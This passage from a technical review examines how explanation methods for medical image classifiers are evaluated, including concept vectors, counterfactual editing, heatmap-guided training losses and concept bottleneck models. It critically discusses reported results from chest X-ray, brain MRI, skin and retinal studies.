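Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the maps agree with what is known about iron in Alzheimer's disease. The location supports this, since the most relevant areas lay in and next to the basal ganglia, but the evidence is weaker on which property of those areas the network used. The channels are identified only by number, and the team suggests that channel 1 responds more to low R2\* values on the left and channel 2 to high values on both sides. They did not test this, for example by raising the R2\* values in the putamen of a healthy person's scan and recording the change in the score. The maps also come from a single network, and the channels in another of the 30 might respond to different features.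 The team also passed relevance back through the network with a rule that keeps only positive contributions. In the tests by Siegel and colleagues, heatmaps that relied mainly on this rule often highlighted brain regions far from the correct one.

In at least one chest X-ray network, researchers have given channels clinical names. *From explanation to intervention* assigns the network's channels to areas such as the upper mediastinum (the upper middle of the chest) and the cardiac silhouette (the outline of the heart), and expresses the diagnosis as rules. Two X-rays were classed as healthy because the "upper mediastinum" channel was on and the "cardiac silhouette" channel was off. Two other channels were assigned to the hilar regions, where the airways and large vessels enter the lungs, and their strength correlated closely with a measure of uneven texture there. This describes a channel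 more specifically than a channel number does, but the channel could also be responding to other properties that vary with that texture.

### Finding concepts automatically

Concept activation vectors require example images for every concept and can only test concepts that somebody thought of. Newer methods search for concepts automatically.

In *Beyond Heatmaps*, Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) cut the training images into patches and run each patch through a pretrained network. They then apply non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds a small set of patterns that can be added together, in amounts of zero or more, to approximate each patch's activations. One patch might consist of 0.7 of pattern 3 and 0.2 of pattern 5. A second network makes the diagnosis from these patterns alone, so the system is a kind of concept bottleneck model. For each image, the system shows which patterns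 it used, where they appeared and how strongly the prediction depended on each.

Hossain and colleagues tested their method on three collections of skin photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. On one of them, PH2, the system separated melanomas from moles with an AUROC of 0.96 while using only 2 of its 10 patterns. PH2 has just 200 images, of which 40 are melanomas, and the team set aside 15% for testing, so the result comes from about 30 images, perhaps six of them melanomas. People added the patterns' descriptive names, such as "pigment-pattern-like", afterwards for display, and nothing in the method checks whether they are accurate.

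*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts with named visual attributes. Software proposes them for each class, such as a yellow beak for a species of bird, and a segmentation model finds them in the training images. The method keeps attributes that appear often enough and together cover enough of the object. For each one, it computes a concept vector by subtracting the average activations of other image segments from the average activations of segments with the attribute. It then multiplies a map of where the concept appears by the LRP relevance, so an area is highlighted only if it both shows the concept and influenced the prediction. Elisha and colleagues tested this on photographs of everyday objects, birds and dogs, but not on medical images. A medical version would need a segmentation model that can reliably find features such as irregular tumour margins.

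Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, explain a network's output without examining its neurons, because neurons often respond to several different things. They describe the input as a sum of elements from a dictionary whose meaning is known in advance, plus a small remainder. One way to measure an element's relevance is to subtract it from the input and record how far the output falls. For heart recordings (ECGs), the elements are waves of known length and position, so a wave's relevance needs no further interpretation. The team also tested the method on handwritten digits and on mass spectra, which show the chemical make-up of a sample. ECGs are medical data but not images, and a dictionary for the signs of disease on a chest X-ray would be much harder to write.

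### Editing the image until the prediction changes

A counterfactual image is a scan changed just enough for the classifier to give a different answer. *GANterfactual*, which explains medical classifiers to people without medical training, gives the main argument for such images, which is that users can compare them directly with the originals. This is especially useful when the difference is in texture.

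The edits usually come from a generator, a network that has learned to produce realistic images. In Singla, Eslami and colleagues' *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (2021), the generator changes a chest X-ray in small steps as the classifier's output moves from one answer to the opposite one. The researchers described the changes with two clinical measures: the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest, and a score for how healthy the costophrenic recess, the corner of the chest where an effusion first collects, looks.

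Suppose a chest is 30 centimetres wide and the heart is 14, a ratio of 0.47. If the heart is 17 centimetres wide in the generated version that the classifier labels as enlarged, the ratio rises to 0.57. This increase does not prove that the classifier uses the heart's width, because the generator may also have added other signs of heart disease.

Researchers have also asked specialists to judge the edited images. In *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), radiologists assessed whether the changes in chest X-rays were clinically relevant. The most thorough study of this kind, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, examined five skin cancer classifiers, including two smartphone apps. For each original image, a generator produced one version that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Two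 dermatologists independently compared thousands of these pairs without knowing which version was which. They said which image looked more like a melanoma, then described every difference in their own words.

The most common difference was darker pigmentation of the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. Four of the five classifiers treated it as a sign of melanoma, as doctors do. The fifth did the opposite on images taken through a dermatoscope, a type of image not in its training data. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks or a bluish-white veil over the lesion, both of which dermatologists look for.

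Other differences were in the healthy skin around the lesion. Hair and visible skin grooves each made some classifiers more likely to predict a benign lesion. In one case, an app mistook a benign lesion for melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. A pinker image made some classifiers more likely to predict a benign lesion and others more likely to predict a malignant one. DeGrave and colleagues suspect that heatmaps would have missed most of these features.

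The method depends on what the dermatologists notice and can describe. They may miss a subtle change that has a large effect on the score, so the number of pairs in which they noted a difference is only a rough guide to how important that difference is. There may also be no name for a pattern that only a network uses.

On heart scans, *MiMICRI* links the edits to named anatomy from the start. Doctors expect high blood pressure to thicken the wall of the left ventricle, so they may want to check that a thinner wall lowers the predicted probability of high blood pressure. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) uses a generator because covering part of a scan with a preset value produces implausible images.

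### Correlated concepts and unwanted edits

A concept vector can represent a property that merely accompanies the intended one. In the example with two neurons, suppose the first responds to irregular margins and the second to tumour size. Suppose also that the class score depends only on size, with a gradient of (0, 3). If the tumours with irregular margins are also larger than those in the comparison images, the vector for "irregular margin" may again be (0.8, 0.6). S is then 1.8, so irregular margins appear to raise the score although they have no effect on it. If the developer compares only tumours of the same size, the vector becomes (1, 0) and S is zero.

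*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tests concept vectors and image editing on the same classifiers. It covers seven signs from a checklist that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma. The image generator has one control for each sign, and turning it from 0 to 1 should add that sign to a skin image without changing anything else. The researchers also trained classifiers to detect a single sign, so they knew which sign a correct explanation should identify.

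One of these test classifiers was supposed to detect the bluish-white veil. The team trained it on images with high and low software estimates for the veil. But the veil is rare, and only 41 of 33,126 images had an estimate of at least 0.5. The two groups therefore differed little in the veil (by 0.33 standard deviations) and much more in visible blood vessels (by 1.22), so the classifier had probably learned to recognise blood vessels and other signs that accompany the veil. Editing images with the blood vessel knob raised its score by 4.9, while the veil knob raised it by only 1.2. By the team's own rule, image editing failed the test. Concept vectors passed because they identified the veil, but their example images came from the same estimates and also mixed the veil with the accompanying signs.

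Rahman and colleagues then built fairer test classifiers. They paired images that differed strongly in one sign but hardly in the other six, and trained four classifiers for each of four signs. Image editing identified the correct sign for all 16 classifiers, while concept vectors did so for 11. A standard software package for concept vectors was tried on three classifiers and was wrong on all of them. They also trained 12 classifiers for three of the signs using estimates from a different model, and image editing identified the correct sign for all 12.

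The choice of layer caused part of the trouble with concept vectors. In two of the network types, only averaging and a linear step follow the last convolutional layer, so the gradient of the class score at that layer is the same for every image. S is then either positive for every image or negative for every image, and the share can only be 0 or 1. Earlier layers, which the team did not test, may give better results. The explanations were also unstable. When the researchers retrained the same type of network from a different random start, the new ranking of the signs had a correlation of only 0.32 with the first, compared with 0.88 for image editing.

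Image editing has the opposite weakness, because a generator can change more than one thing at a time. Turning up the pigmentation knob raised the pigmentation estimate by 3.2 standard deviations and the veil estimate by 7.2. Three of the seven knobs affected their own sign less than another knob did. A change in the score can therefore be attributed only to the whole edit, not to the sign the knob is named after.

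Such side effects can also hide a classifier's response. In real images, visible blood vessels were the sign most closely associated with the melanoma classifiers' scores, but turning up the blood vessel knob raised the scores by only 0.29 on average. A later analysis by the team suggests that the added vessels raised the scores by 0.40 to 1.25, depending on the classifier, but that the same edit weakened other signs, which lowered the scores by 0.12 to 0.77.

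Even a classifier that has learned nothing about a disease can respond to edits. Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, and 11 of them responded most strongly to the pigmentation knob. A top ranking for pigmentation is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses it to recognise melanoma. The size of the response is better evidence. Classifiers trained on the real labels responded about four times as strongly, relative to the normal spread of their scores, as those trained on shuffled labels. The pigmentation knob raised the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on one collection and all 6 trained on another. DeGrave and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion about pigmentation, using a different generator and dermatologists as judges, so this is one of the better-supported claims about what these classifiers use.

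A generator can also alter features that the classifier does not use. According to *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024), this is a particular risk when the method has access only to the classifier's output, because the output gives the generator little guidance. DeGrave and colleagues trained their generator to change a feature only if the change moved the prediction in the intended direction. This does not separate features that the generator always changes together. The surrounding skin was darker in many of their malignant versions, which could mean that the classifiers respond to skin colour, lighting, or both.

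*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses only the classifier to calculate what would have to change in a healthy image for it to be classified as diseased. Because there is no generator, the result cannot reflect a generator's biases. No one has yet tested whether clinicians find these images useful.

Ordinary image software can edit a few simple properties, such as colour. DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of 20,260 skin images towards pink by a fixed formula. The shift made one classifier's predictions more benign and another's more malignant, as the generated images had. This confirms that the tint itself affects the predictions. No comparable formula can add an irregular pigment network to a mole without changing anything else.

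## Can a classifier be trained so that its heatmaps fall on the right anatomy?

The loss that trained CheXNet has no term for position, but developers who have anatomical masks can add one:

L = L_class + λ · Σᵢ (1 − Mᵢ) · |Rᵢ|

L_class is the ordinary classification loss and Rᵢ is the relevance of pixel i. Mᵢ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, so the sum counts only relevance outside the mask. λ sets the weight of this sum.

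Suppose λ is 0.5 and training could lead to either of two networks. The first has a classification loss of 0.20 and places a relevance of 0.6 outside the lungs, for a total loss of 0.50. The second has a classification loss of 0.25 but places only 0.1 outside the lungs, for a total loss of 0.30. Training favours the second network, although it fits the labels slightly less well. Training requires computing a heatmap at every step, but the finished classifier runs without heatmaps or masks.

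### Rewarding relevance inside the brain

Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, turned the penalty into a reward. Their network separates people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using MRI scans of the whole head, and its loss is

L = L_class − Σᵢ Mᵢ · Rᵢ

where M is a mask of the brain. LRP divides a fixed total among the voxels, so a gain inside the brain is a loss outside it. If the total is 1 and the brain has 0.6 of it, the second term is −0.6. Moving another 0.3 from the scalp to the brain lowers the term to −0.9.

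It might seem simpler to remove the skull from the scans before training, as many researchers do. But this leaves an artificial edge around the brain, which a network can learn from, and the software that makes the cut may work differently on patients and healthy people. The team therefore compared all three approaches on 264 scans from 128 patients and 378 scans from 290 healthy people. The balanced accuracies were:

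| Alignment with a standard brain | Whole head | Skull removed | Whole head, relevance-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% |
| Linear | 74.3% | 79.5% | 86.2% |
| Non-linear | 77.6% | 82.1% | 83.5% |

The relevance-guided networks did best in every row. They beat the networks trained on skull-stripped scans by 1.4 to 6.7 percentage points, but results typically varied by 3 to 6 points between the five data splits. A simple statistical model using only the volumes of the brain, grey matter and ventricles reached 82.0%. All the scans came from one scanner, and there was no separate test set.

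The heatmaps changed more than the accuracy. In the ordinary networks, most of the relevance lay on the scalp and skull. Removing the skull from the images shifted the relevance to the surface of the brain, where the software had cut the skull away. In the relevance-guided networks, the relevance lay deep in the brain beside the ventricles, and the top 10% of voxels held about 75% of the total relevance, compared with 20% in the ordinary networks.

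The team selected these networks using a threshold of 90% of the relevance inside the brain mask, so the fact that the relevance lay inside the brain is not a finding. (The later study of iron by Tinauer and colleagues used the same loss with a threshold of 95%.) The position beside the ventricles is more informative, because the mask covered the whole brain. Siegel and colleagues found that LRP tends to highlight the edges of the ventricles, but this can't fully explain the position, because LRP highlighted other places in the other networks. The team could not tell whether the relevance-guided networks responded to larger ventricles, damaged white matter or iron.

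### Penalising only a dominant background

*Learning To Focus* (Hossain, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) presents a more lenient penalty called Locus. The masks come from a segmentation foundation model, a large pretrained model that outlines the structure named in a text prompt, such as "lungs". Such a model often outlines only one lung when given a whole chest X-ray, so the researchers divide the image into patches, prompt the model for each patch and join the results.

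Locus compares two averages from the Grad-CAM map, F for the pixels inside the mask and B for the pixels outside it:

penalty = max(0, B − F)

If B is 0.6 and F is 0.4, the penalty is 0.2. The team weighted the penalty by 0.1, so it adds 0.02 to the loss. If the two values are swapped, the penalty is zero and training no longer pushes relevance towards the organ. The researchers chose this rule because tissue around an organ can help with a diagnosis, and because the rule tolerates rough masks.

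The rule is very lenient, because even a uniform heatmap incurs no penalty. In that case F equals B and the anatomical enrichment is 1. Suppose instead that the lungs fill 40% of an X-ray, with F at 0.6 and B at 0.4. The lungs then contribute 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to the total relevance, and the rest of the image contributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The penalty is still zero even though half of the relevance lies outside the lungs.

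The team compared Locus with ordinary training, with training on images whose background was black, and with MGA, a stricter method that rewards close overlap between the Grad-CAM map and a mask. With a ResNet, the accuracies were:

| Task | Ordinary | Black background | MGA | Locus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 84.0% | 76.9% | 81.2% | 86.5% |
| Pneumonia in children | 89.9% | 90.5% | 89.9% | 92.2% |
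| Bone tumours | 81.5% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Cell types on tissue slides | 76.5% | 74.0% | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| Chest diseases | 80.6% | 81.5% | 79.7% | 88.3% |
| Scars in heart muscle | 76.4% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 83.2% |

Two other network types gave similar results. Locus was the most accurate method in 17 of the 18 combinations of task and network, and its gain over ordinary training ranged from 1.1 to 9.6 percentage points. The exception was chest diseases with an EfficientNet, where MGA reached 88.6% and Locus 87.8%.

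These figures come without error ranges, so small differences may be due to chance. In a further experiment on breast ultrasound, for example, accuracy was 86.7% with ordinary training. With Locus, it was 87.8% at penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, 86.7% at 0.7, and 85.7% at 0.3. These percentages correspond to 86, 85 and 84 correct answers out of 98, so the differences probably amount to one or two images. The larger gains on the bigger collections are harder to attribute to chance.

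The evidence that Locus makes a classifier rely on the right anatomy is weaker, because Hossain and colleagues show example pictures but do not report a hit rate or a relevance share. The pictures are Grad-CAM maps, the same kind of map that the penalty acts on during training. In many of them, the heat follows the lungs, the bone or the heart muscle more closely than it does after ordinary training. The difference is hard to see on tissue slides, and with a ResNet, the maps of breast and chest images were already about as well focused after ordinary training.

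### Learning the layers first

SAIL, developed by Chang and colleagues for optical coherence tomography scans of the retina, does not penalise heatmaps at all. A network first learns to outline the layers of the retina, using two collections with 316 labelled scans. Its encoder compresses each scan into coarse features, and its decoder restores the detail needed to draw borders. The researchers then train the same network to recognise disease from a mixture of both:

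mixture = α · encoder feature + (1 − α) · decoder feature

Training sets α to a single value between 0 and 1, which applies at every position in the image. If α is 0.7 and a position has an encoder feature of 2 and a decoder feature of 4, the mixture there is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6. The classifier calculates its class score from the mixture, and Grad-CAM draws the heatmap from the same mixture.

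For diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, 81.6% of SAIL's relevance fell inside the retina, compared with 45.3% for a variant that used only the encoder features, without the mixture. SAIL's AUROC of 0.978 was close to the variant's 0.977 and to the 0.981 of the best model, RETFound, which was pretrained on a large collection of retinal images.

Being inside the retina is a low bar, since a map that covered every layer equally would reach 100%. The researchers therefore also added up the relevance in each layer. They recorded the three layers that most often ranked highest, how much of the relevance the top three had, and how often the same three came out on top:

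| Disease | Top three layers | Share of relevance | Same three on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic macular oedema | Outer nuclear layer, junction of the inner and outer segments, outer plexiform layer | 57.6% | 51.2% |
| Age-related macular degeneration | Outer segment layer, outer segment complex, pigment epithelium | 63.0% | 71.6% |
| Glaucoma | Inner nuclear layer, outer plexiform layer, outer nuclear layer | 58.7% | 51.5% |
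| Epiretinal membrane | Ganglion cell layer, inner plexiform layer, nerve fibre layer | 60.5% | 60.1% |

Most of this fits what doctors know. For example, an epiretinal membrane grows on the inner surface of the retina and pulls on the inner layers. The exception is glaucoma, which destroys the nerve fibres that leave the eye. Doctors traditionally look for it in the nerve fibre layer, but that layer is not among the top three.

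Chang and colleagues point to studies in which the middle layers also changed in glaucoma. Another possible reason is that the ranking uses total relevance without correcting for area, which favours thick layers, although the nerve fibre layer was on the list for epiretinal membranes. Ranking the layers by enrichment would help to settle this. Errors in the automatic layer outlines could also affect the results, especially in eyes with severe disease.

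### A different model or only a different map

The brain tumour study by Akter and colleagues gives the main reason to be cautious about all these results. Its extra training term, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, needs no masks. It rewards a match between the maps of a scan and its flipped or cropped copy, and penalises similarity to the maps of other scans. With one other scan for comparison, the term is

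−log( e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + e^(d/τ)) )

where s is the similarity of the matching maps, d is the similarity to the other scan's map, and τ is 0.5. If s is 0.9 and d is 0.4, the term is 0.31. If s drops to 0.5, it rises to 0.60. Nothing in the formula refers to a tumour, and a network that relied on a shortcut could satisfy it as long as the heat followed the shortcut when the scan was flipped.

The hit rate nevertheless rose by nearly nine percentage points, but the tests of faithfulness gave conflicting results, even within a single tumour type. For meningiomas, the deletion area improved from 0.69 to 0.41 and a test that removes whole regions improved from 0.44 to 0.53, but the insertion area worsened from 0.96 to 0.90. For gliomas, insertion improved from 0.81 to 0.92 and region removal worsened slightly. For pituitary tumours, both versions of the network were right more than 94% of the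 time but had hit rates below 13%.

The data may partly explain this. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks predicted tumour type in this collection from information outside the tumour, such as which slice the collection's creators had chosen. The study does not prove that the extra term left the network's reasoning unchanged.

Still, a heatmap can improve while the network keeps its shortcut. Suppose the network adds 2 to the class score whenever a laterality marker's brightness exceeds 0.5. On an X-ray where the brightness is 0.9, removing the marker would lower the score by 2, but making it slightly brighter or darker doesn't change the score, so the marker's gradient is zero and a penalty on gradients has no effect.

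A penalty on Grad-CAM maps has a different loophole. Each cell has a large receptive field, so a cell over the lung can contain information from a marker near the shoulder. Training can therefore satisfy the penalty by moving the marker's information into the lung cells. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) criticises training on Grad-CAM maps for a similar reason, and argues that an extra term like this is useful only if the heatmap is already faithful. The paper reports that training on more faithful maps also made networks rely on the same evidence after an image was moved or rotated.

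SAIL has no penalty for the classifier to evade, but its decoder had learned to outline the retina before the classifier's training began, so the heatmap's retinal shape might come from the decoder. Chang and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps from ten places in the same trained classifier, and the share of relevance inside the retina ranged from 11.8% to 81.6%. The highest value came from the mixture and the next highest, 62.8%, from a layer of the encoder. Because the classifier and its predictions were the same each time, the 81.6% depends as much on the layer chosen for the map as on the classifier.

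There is a good argument for choosing the mixture, because everything that affects the class score passes through it, while a map from the decoder covers only one of the two routes to that score. The decoder's features alone also don't produce a retina-shaped map, since a variant that used only those features had a share of 50.3%. But a cell of the mixture inside the retina can contain information from outside it.

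The faithfulness tests are also inconclusive for SAIL. Its deletion area was better than the encoder-only variant's (0.543 versus 0.740), but its insertion area was worse (0.636 versus 0.751). A more direct test would replace everything outside the retina with the background of another scan. If this changed SAIL's predictions less than an ordinary network's, that would be good evidence that SAIL relies more on the retina.

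### Accuracy on new data

Accuracy on new data can help show, without relying on heatmaps, whether a penalty has stopped a network from using a shortcut. If it has, the network should stay accurate when the shortcut no longer predicts the disease.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, 2019) tested this on chest X-rays. For enlarged hearts, they took 90% of the training images with the disease from a Spanish collection and 10% from an American one, then reversed the proportions in the test images. For pneumonia, they did the same with the direction of the X-ray beam. A network that learned to recognise the collection or the direction would therefore do badly on the test.

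They tried two penalties on gradients outside a mask, Right for the Right Reasons and GradMask. A third method, ActDiff, does not use heatmaps. It shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises any change this causes in the network's internal features. In the table, overlap is the IoU between the mask and a heatmap from Integrated Gradients:

| Training | Enlarged heart, AUROC | Enlarged heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, overlap |
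|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUROC from far below chance to 0.68, so the network must have relied less on the direction of the beam. Yet its heatmaps overlapped less with the marked areas than before. GradMask had the best overlap, but its AUROC was no better than guessing. When the training images had no built-in shortcut, neither gradient penalty changed the AUROC by more than 0.01. Viviano and colleagues concluded that a heatmap's position may not reliably indicate whether a network will work on new data, though they had tested only small collections with very strong shortcuts.

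A later study had more success with a penalty on LRP maps. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, call their network ISNet and train it to have little relevance, positive or negative, outside the lungs. In one experiment they added a small shape to the background of the training X-rays, such as a triangle for COVID-19 and a circle for pneumonia. They then tested the networks with the same shapes, without shapes, and with shapes that pointed to the wrong diagnosis. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as a perfect result:

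| Network | Same shapes | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM maps (GAIN) | 0.410 | 0.306 | 0.219 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.426 |
| Lungs cut out before classification | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.618 |
| ISNet | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

The ordinary network had relied heavily on the shapes, while ISNet's results did not change at all. This is the best evidence so far that a penalty on heatmaps can change what a classifier uses. The network trained on its Grad-CAM maps still lost accuracy when the shapes changed, as expected if information can move between cells. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) attributes LRP's success to the way it follows each neuron's influence on the next. Reducing the relevance that reaches the background should therefore reduce the background's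 influence on the output.

ISNet also did better than the ordinary network on X-rays from other hospitals that had no added shapes. Its average F1 score for COVID-19, pneumonia and normal X-rays was 0.773, compared with 0.546 for the ordinary network. Its AUROC for tuberculosis was 0.809, compared with 0.576. On tuberculosis images from the same sources as the training data, ISNet scored slightly lower than the ordinary network. This pattern would be expected if ISNet had stopped using a shortcut, because the shortcut still works on images from those sources.

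Comparable evidence is missing for the other three methods. The relevance-guided brain networks have not been tested on scans from a second scanner. The Locus team tested its model on chest X-rays with added blur, noise and changes in brightness and contrast. Accuracy fell less than after ordinary training, but a blurred X-ray from the same hospital can still contain the same shortcuts. SAIL was about as accurate as its best competitor, so its accuracy does not suggest that it relies on different evidence. *Disease‐driven domain generalization for neuroimaging‐based assessment of Alzheimer's disease* goes further by testing its network on groups of patients from other studies. The network learned to focus on brain regions linked to the disease and performed consistently well on these groups. The researchers also compared the regions it focused on with damage found after death.

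Another option is to keep the heatmap out of the training so it can serve as a check. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) uses boxes or masks to control where evidence flows inside the network, then draws ordinary Grad-CAM maps. In one photograph of a bird on a tree, the ordinary network's map highlighted the bark, while the new network's map highlighted the bird. A medical version would still need a test like the one with the misleading shapes.

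Even a penalty that works perfectly can only keep the network from using certain locations. The direction of the X-ray beam changes how both the lungs and the shoulders look, so a lung mask does not remove that cue. Removing it requires some control over which property the network uses, so some models apply spatial penalties to a separate map for each concept.

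## Can a model be built to give each finding its own map?

Grad-CAM and LRP start from a class score and work backwards to the image, and either can misrepresent how the network reached that score. Some newer classifiers compute a map first and calculate the score from it.

### Scoring each patch separately

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, divide a chest X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels into 64 square patches. One network scores each patch for 14 labels, such as pleural effusion, without access to the other patches. The class score Z for a label is the average of the patch scores z:

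Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₆₄) / 64

If there were only four patches, with scores of 6, 2, −1 and 1, the class score would be 2 and the probability 0.88. The patch scores are the heatmap, and anyone can check that they produce the class score. Unlike a Grad-CAM cell, a patch score depends only on the pixels in that patch.

A map of 64 squares looks coarse, so the researchers shift the image in small steps and average the resulting maps. With one-pixel steps, this takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 passes through the network. Because the smooth map is an average over shifted copies, only the original 64-square map shows exactly what makes up the score the doctor receives.

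On the ten CheXlocalize findings, the average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for the same type of network applied to whole images. The average hit rate was 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM maps of the ordinary network. This advantage looks less secure in the results Wienholt and colleagues report for each finding, because Grad-CAM did better on six of the ten. The patch maps were far ahead on support devices (0.668 against 0.272), pneumothorax (0.794 against 0.195) and lung lesions (0.564 against 0.216). But the error ranges for pneumothorax and lung lesions are very wide, and without these two findings the average hit rates are 0.437 for the patch maps and 0.418 for Grad-CAM.

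A second version of the maps multiplies each patch score by the probability for the whole image. Its average hit rate was slightly lower, at 0.471, but it beat Grad-CAM on nine of the ten findings. For correctly detected findings, both versions overlapped less with the radiologists' outlines than Grad-CAM did (0.16 to 0.17, compared with 0.23).

Wienholt and colleagues, like Petsiuk and colleagues, consider such scores a poor test of an explanation. They show an X-ray that the network wrongly classified as a pneumothorax, on which the patch map traces the chest tube. The design made it possible to see that the network was using the tube as a shortcut, but did not prevent it from doing so.

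Working in patches limits the context available to the network. If the X-ray spans 35 centimetres, each patch is 4.4 centimetres wide, so no patch contains both borders of the heart, and the network cannot compare the heart's width with the chest's. It has to recognise an enlarged heart from local signs, which may be why the hottest point of the unscaled map lay on the heart in only 27% of these cases. Wienholt and colleagues give pulmonary congestion as an example of a finding that needs wider context, since doctors recognise it from an enlarged heart together with changes in both lungs. Over all 14 labels, the patch model's AUROC was 0.902, compared with 0.911 for the ordinary network, and pneumonia was the only label on which it did clearly worse.

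### Concept bottleneck models

A patch map shows how much each place contributed to a label, but not which property of the place mattered. A concept bottleneck model first estimates a list of named concepts from the image and then calculates the diagnosis from those estimates alone. Suppose a model for breast ultrasound gives a probability of 0.9 for an irregular margin, 0.6 for a shadow beneath the lump and 0.2 for an oval shape. If the weights are 2, 1 and −1.5 and the constant is −1, the class score for cancer is

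2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.2 − 1 = 1.1

which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. A doctor who considers the margin smooth can set that concept to 0. The score then falls to −0.7 and the probability to 0.33.

The concept labels usually apply to the whole image, so the problem of labels without locations also arises when the network predicts concepts, before it reaches a diagnosis. If most tumours with irregular margins also cast a shadow, a network can estimate "irregular margin" correctly from the shadow. A doctor's correction to that estimate would change the diagnosis for that patient, but the network would keep using the shadow.

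Tests on photographs show that this happens. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) compared several concept bottleneck models on birds and everyday objects and found that a model can predict concepts accurately while its heatmaps mostly miss the named part. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines whether a bird model's evidence lies on the named body part or on a neighbouring one. The result was 0.519, close to chance, with concept labels assigned to whole species, and 0.569 with labels for each photograph. The audited network, like MedicalPatchNet, processes small patches, so restricting a network to patches doesn't ensure that it relies on the right ones.

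### Two zones in breast ultrasound

*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Tonmoy, Che and colleagues, 2026) gives every concept its own map and trains each map to stay in a suitable place. The network reduces an ultrasound image to a grid of 14 by 14 cells and computes maps for 16 concepts on it. The concepts come from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for describing breast lesions. Most describe features of the lesion itself, such as its shape, margin and brightness. The rest describe the tissue beneath it, which can look brighter or darker than its surroundings because of how the lesion transmits sound.

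The researchers derive two zones from a radiologist's outline of the lesion. One is the lesion, slightly widened. The other is a band directly beneath it, as tall as the lesion but at least 10 and at most 50 pixels high. Two penalties, similar to those that other researchers apply to the heatmaps of ordinary classifiers, push each map into its zone:

separation = max(0, 0.1 − (I − O))

concentration = 1 − relevance share of the zone

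I is the average value of the map inside the zone and O is the average outside. Suppose the zone fills 20% of the grid, I is 0.6 and O is 0.2. The separation penalty is zero because I exceeds O by more than 0.1. But the zone contributes 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 to the total and the rest of the grid contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the relevance share is 0.12 / 0.28 = 0.43 and the concentration penalty is 0.57. Training therefore continues to push the map into the zone, whereas the Locus penalty would already be zero.

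To turn a map into a concept score, the model averages the highest quarter of its cells. A linear classifier then calculates the diagnosis from the 16 concept probabilities. The model needs lesion outlines only during training. The results, with the standard deviation over five splits of the data, were:

| Measure | Ordinary network | Plain concept bottleneck | With zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, AUROC | 0.874 ± 0.023 | 0.869 ± 0.040 | 0.892 ± 0.012 |
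| Concepts, AUROC | – | 0.741 ± 0.037 | 0.771 ± 0.023 |
| Relevance share, lesion | – | 0.149 ± 0.023 | 0.815 ± 0.071 |
| Relevance share, band beneath | – | 0.099 ± 0.020 | 0.585 ± 0.165 |
| Hit rate, lesion | – | 0.211 ± 0.043 | 0.915 ± 0.046 |
| Hit rate, band beneath | – | 0.091 ± 0.011 | 0.661 ± 0.178 |

The relevance shares rose far more than they varied between splits. The diagnostic AUROC rose by only 0.023, less than the plain model's standard deviation, so this gain may be due to chance.

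A test with smaller training outlines gives another reason to doubt that the better maps improved the diagnosis. Tonmoy and colleagues trimmed the edges of the outlines by increasing amounts, trained a new model each time and scored it with zones from the original outlines. The relevance share in the lesion zone rose to between 0.841 and 0.879, but the AUROC for the diagnosis fell to between 0.853 and 0.878, about the level of the plain bottleneck model. They suggest that slightly smaller outlines make the maps less likely to extend past the border. They also see a decline once the outlines become much too small, but the AUROC was 0.853 with the lightest trimming and 0.856 with the heaviest, so the data hardly support a threshold.

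The model is scored on the same kind of zone it learned to fill. A high relevance share shows that it can find lesions in new images without being given an outline, which is useful. It doesn't show that the map for "irregular margin" responds to the margin, because all the concepts that describe the lesion share one zone, and their maps could be identical and still score perfectly. Tonmoy and colleagues acknowledge that the zones may bias the evaluation.

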